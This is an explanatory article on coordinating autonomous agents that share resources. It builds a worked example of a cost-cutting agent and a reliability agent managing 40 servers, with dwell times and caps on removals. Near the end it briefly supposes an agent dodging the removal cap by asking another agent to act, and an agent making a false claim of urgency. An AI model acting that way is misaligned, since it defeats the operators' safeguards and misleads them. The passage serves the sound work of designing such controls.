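A mobile operator can uninstall an xApp that causes trouble, whoever built it. Inside a company, a manager can likewise remove a troublesome AI agent, but only if someone knows that the agents share a resource. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes programmers who each delegate work to their own agent, which may have no information about the others. The project has an owner, but no single agent's instructions cover the combined result.

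In cloud computing, *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) finds no system for coordinating changes in advance. Operators and agents submit changes directly to the cloud provider and learn about a conflict when the provider rejects one. This error comes late, and a change that is valid but harmful may not produce one. The paper also notes that most operations don't conflict, so putting every change through slow approval would waste a lot of time.

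When a conflict between different companies' agents causes harm, the law doesn't yet make clear who is responsible. According to Hammond and colleagues, an agent's developer and user may both avoid liability if neither intended the harm or should reasonably have expected it. When several agents contribute, joint and several liability could help by letting the victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. But courts first have to decide who is responsible for each agent, which would be easier if identifiers linked agents to their owners.

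Until then, whoever runs the shared resource is often in the best position to act. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms exploited and worsened a market imbalance. Control of the market was enough to halt trading temporarily, even if the algorithms had different owners.

### A constructed example with two agents and 40 servers

In this invented example, a company runs its website on 40 identical servers. Daytime demand would fully occupy 20 of them, so average utilization is 50%. A cost-cutting agent switches servers off and a reliability agent switches them on. Each checks utilization every two minutes and normally switches two servers at a time.

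Similar loops occur in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing server clusters. *Kivi* (2023), which presents a tool for verifying cluster management, lists failures in which one Kubernetes component kept placing programs on machines while another kept removing them.

The company starts with a conflict map. A cross means that the setting affects the result.

| Setting | Which agent changes it | Cost | Response time | Recovery after a failure |
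|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of running servers | Both | × | × | × |
| Size of each server | Cost-cutting | × | × | |
| Spare servers at a second site | Reliability | × | | × |
| Storage time for backups | Cost-cutting | × | | × |

The first row shows a direct conflict. The second is indirect, because smaller servers fill up sooner and the reliability agent then adds more of them. The map leaves out a backup that another team runs every night on two of the servers. Those servers look idle at 3 a.m., and if the cost-cutting agent switches them off, the backup fails. This implicit conflict may go unnoticed until someone needs the backup.

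The company then checks whether the targets are compatible. Suppose the cost-cutting agent removes servers when utilization is below 70%, and the reliability agent adds them when it is above 60%. At daytime demand, the first accepts at most 28 servers and the second at least 34, so they will keep undoing each other's changes. If the company lowers the cost-cutting agent's limit to 50% and raises the reliability agent's to 65%, both accept any number from 31 to 40.

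A new server takes five minutes to start, and the agents read average utilization over the previous five minutes, so the loop delay is ten minutes. When demand rises, the reliability agent could add two servers at each of minutes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 before its data fully reflect the first addition. It would then have added ten servers when two might have been enough. A dwell time of 12 minutes prevents this, because by minute 12 the data cover only the period since the first two servers started.

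The dwell time applies to the number of servers, whichever agent changed it last. If the cost-cutting agent removed two servers just before a rush, the reliability agent would have to wait to restore them. The company therefore gives the reliability agent priority and lets it reverse a removal immediately. With the original, incompatible targets, a dwell time without this exception would only have slowed the conflict to five changes an hour.

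Now suppose a broken meter reports no traffic. The cost-cutting agent keeps removing servers, and the reliability agent reads the same meter, so it adds none. The site runs out of spare capacity once 20 servers are off. The company's cap of four removals in any 60 minutes delays this considerably.

| Safeguards in force | Minutes until 20 servers are off |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Dwell time of 12 minutes | 108 |
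| Dwell time and cap of four removals an hour | 252 |

The cap also blocks a single command to remove 20 servers, which the dwell time alone would allow. But it costs money on ordinary evenings. If demand halves and 20 servers would be enough, removing the other 20 gradually uses 42 more server-hours than switching them off at once, slightly more than the whole fleet uses in an hour.

The cap has to count removals by every agent, or the cost-cutting agent could get around it by asking the reliability agent to switch servers off. It should also count lost capacity, because halving the size of all 40 servers removes as much capacity as switching off 20.

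| Measure | Failure it stops | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict map | An unexpected dispute over the number of servers | The backup that nobody listed |
| Compatible targets | Endless adding and removing | Both agents trusting a broken meter |
| Dwell time | Repeated additions based on old data | One very large change |
| Cap on removals | Rapid loss of capacity | Removal of one vital server |
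| Priority for reliability | A cost saving that blocks an urgent addition | A false claim of urgency |
| Keeping a removed server's disk for a week | Permanent loss of the data on it | Work that didn't run while the server was off |

None of these measures protects the nightly backup. Before starting the agents, the person responsible for the servers should ask every team what it runs on them and exclude the two backup servers from automatic removal. The backup team also needs its own alarm for missed runs, because neither agent monitors them.
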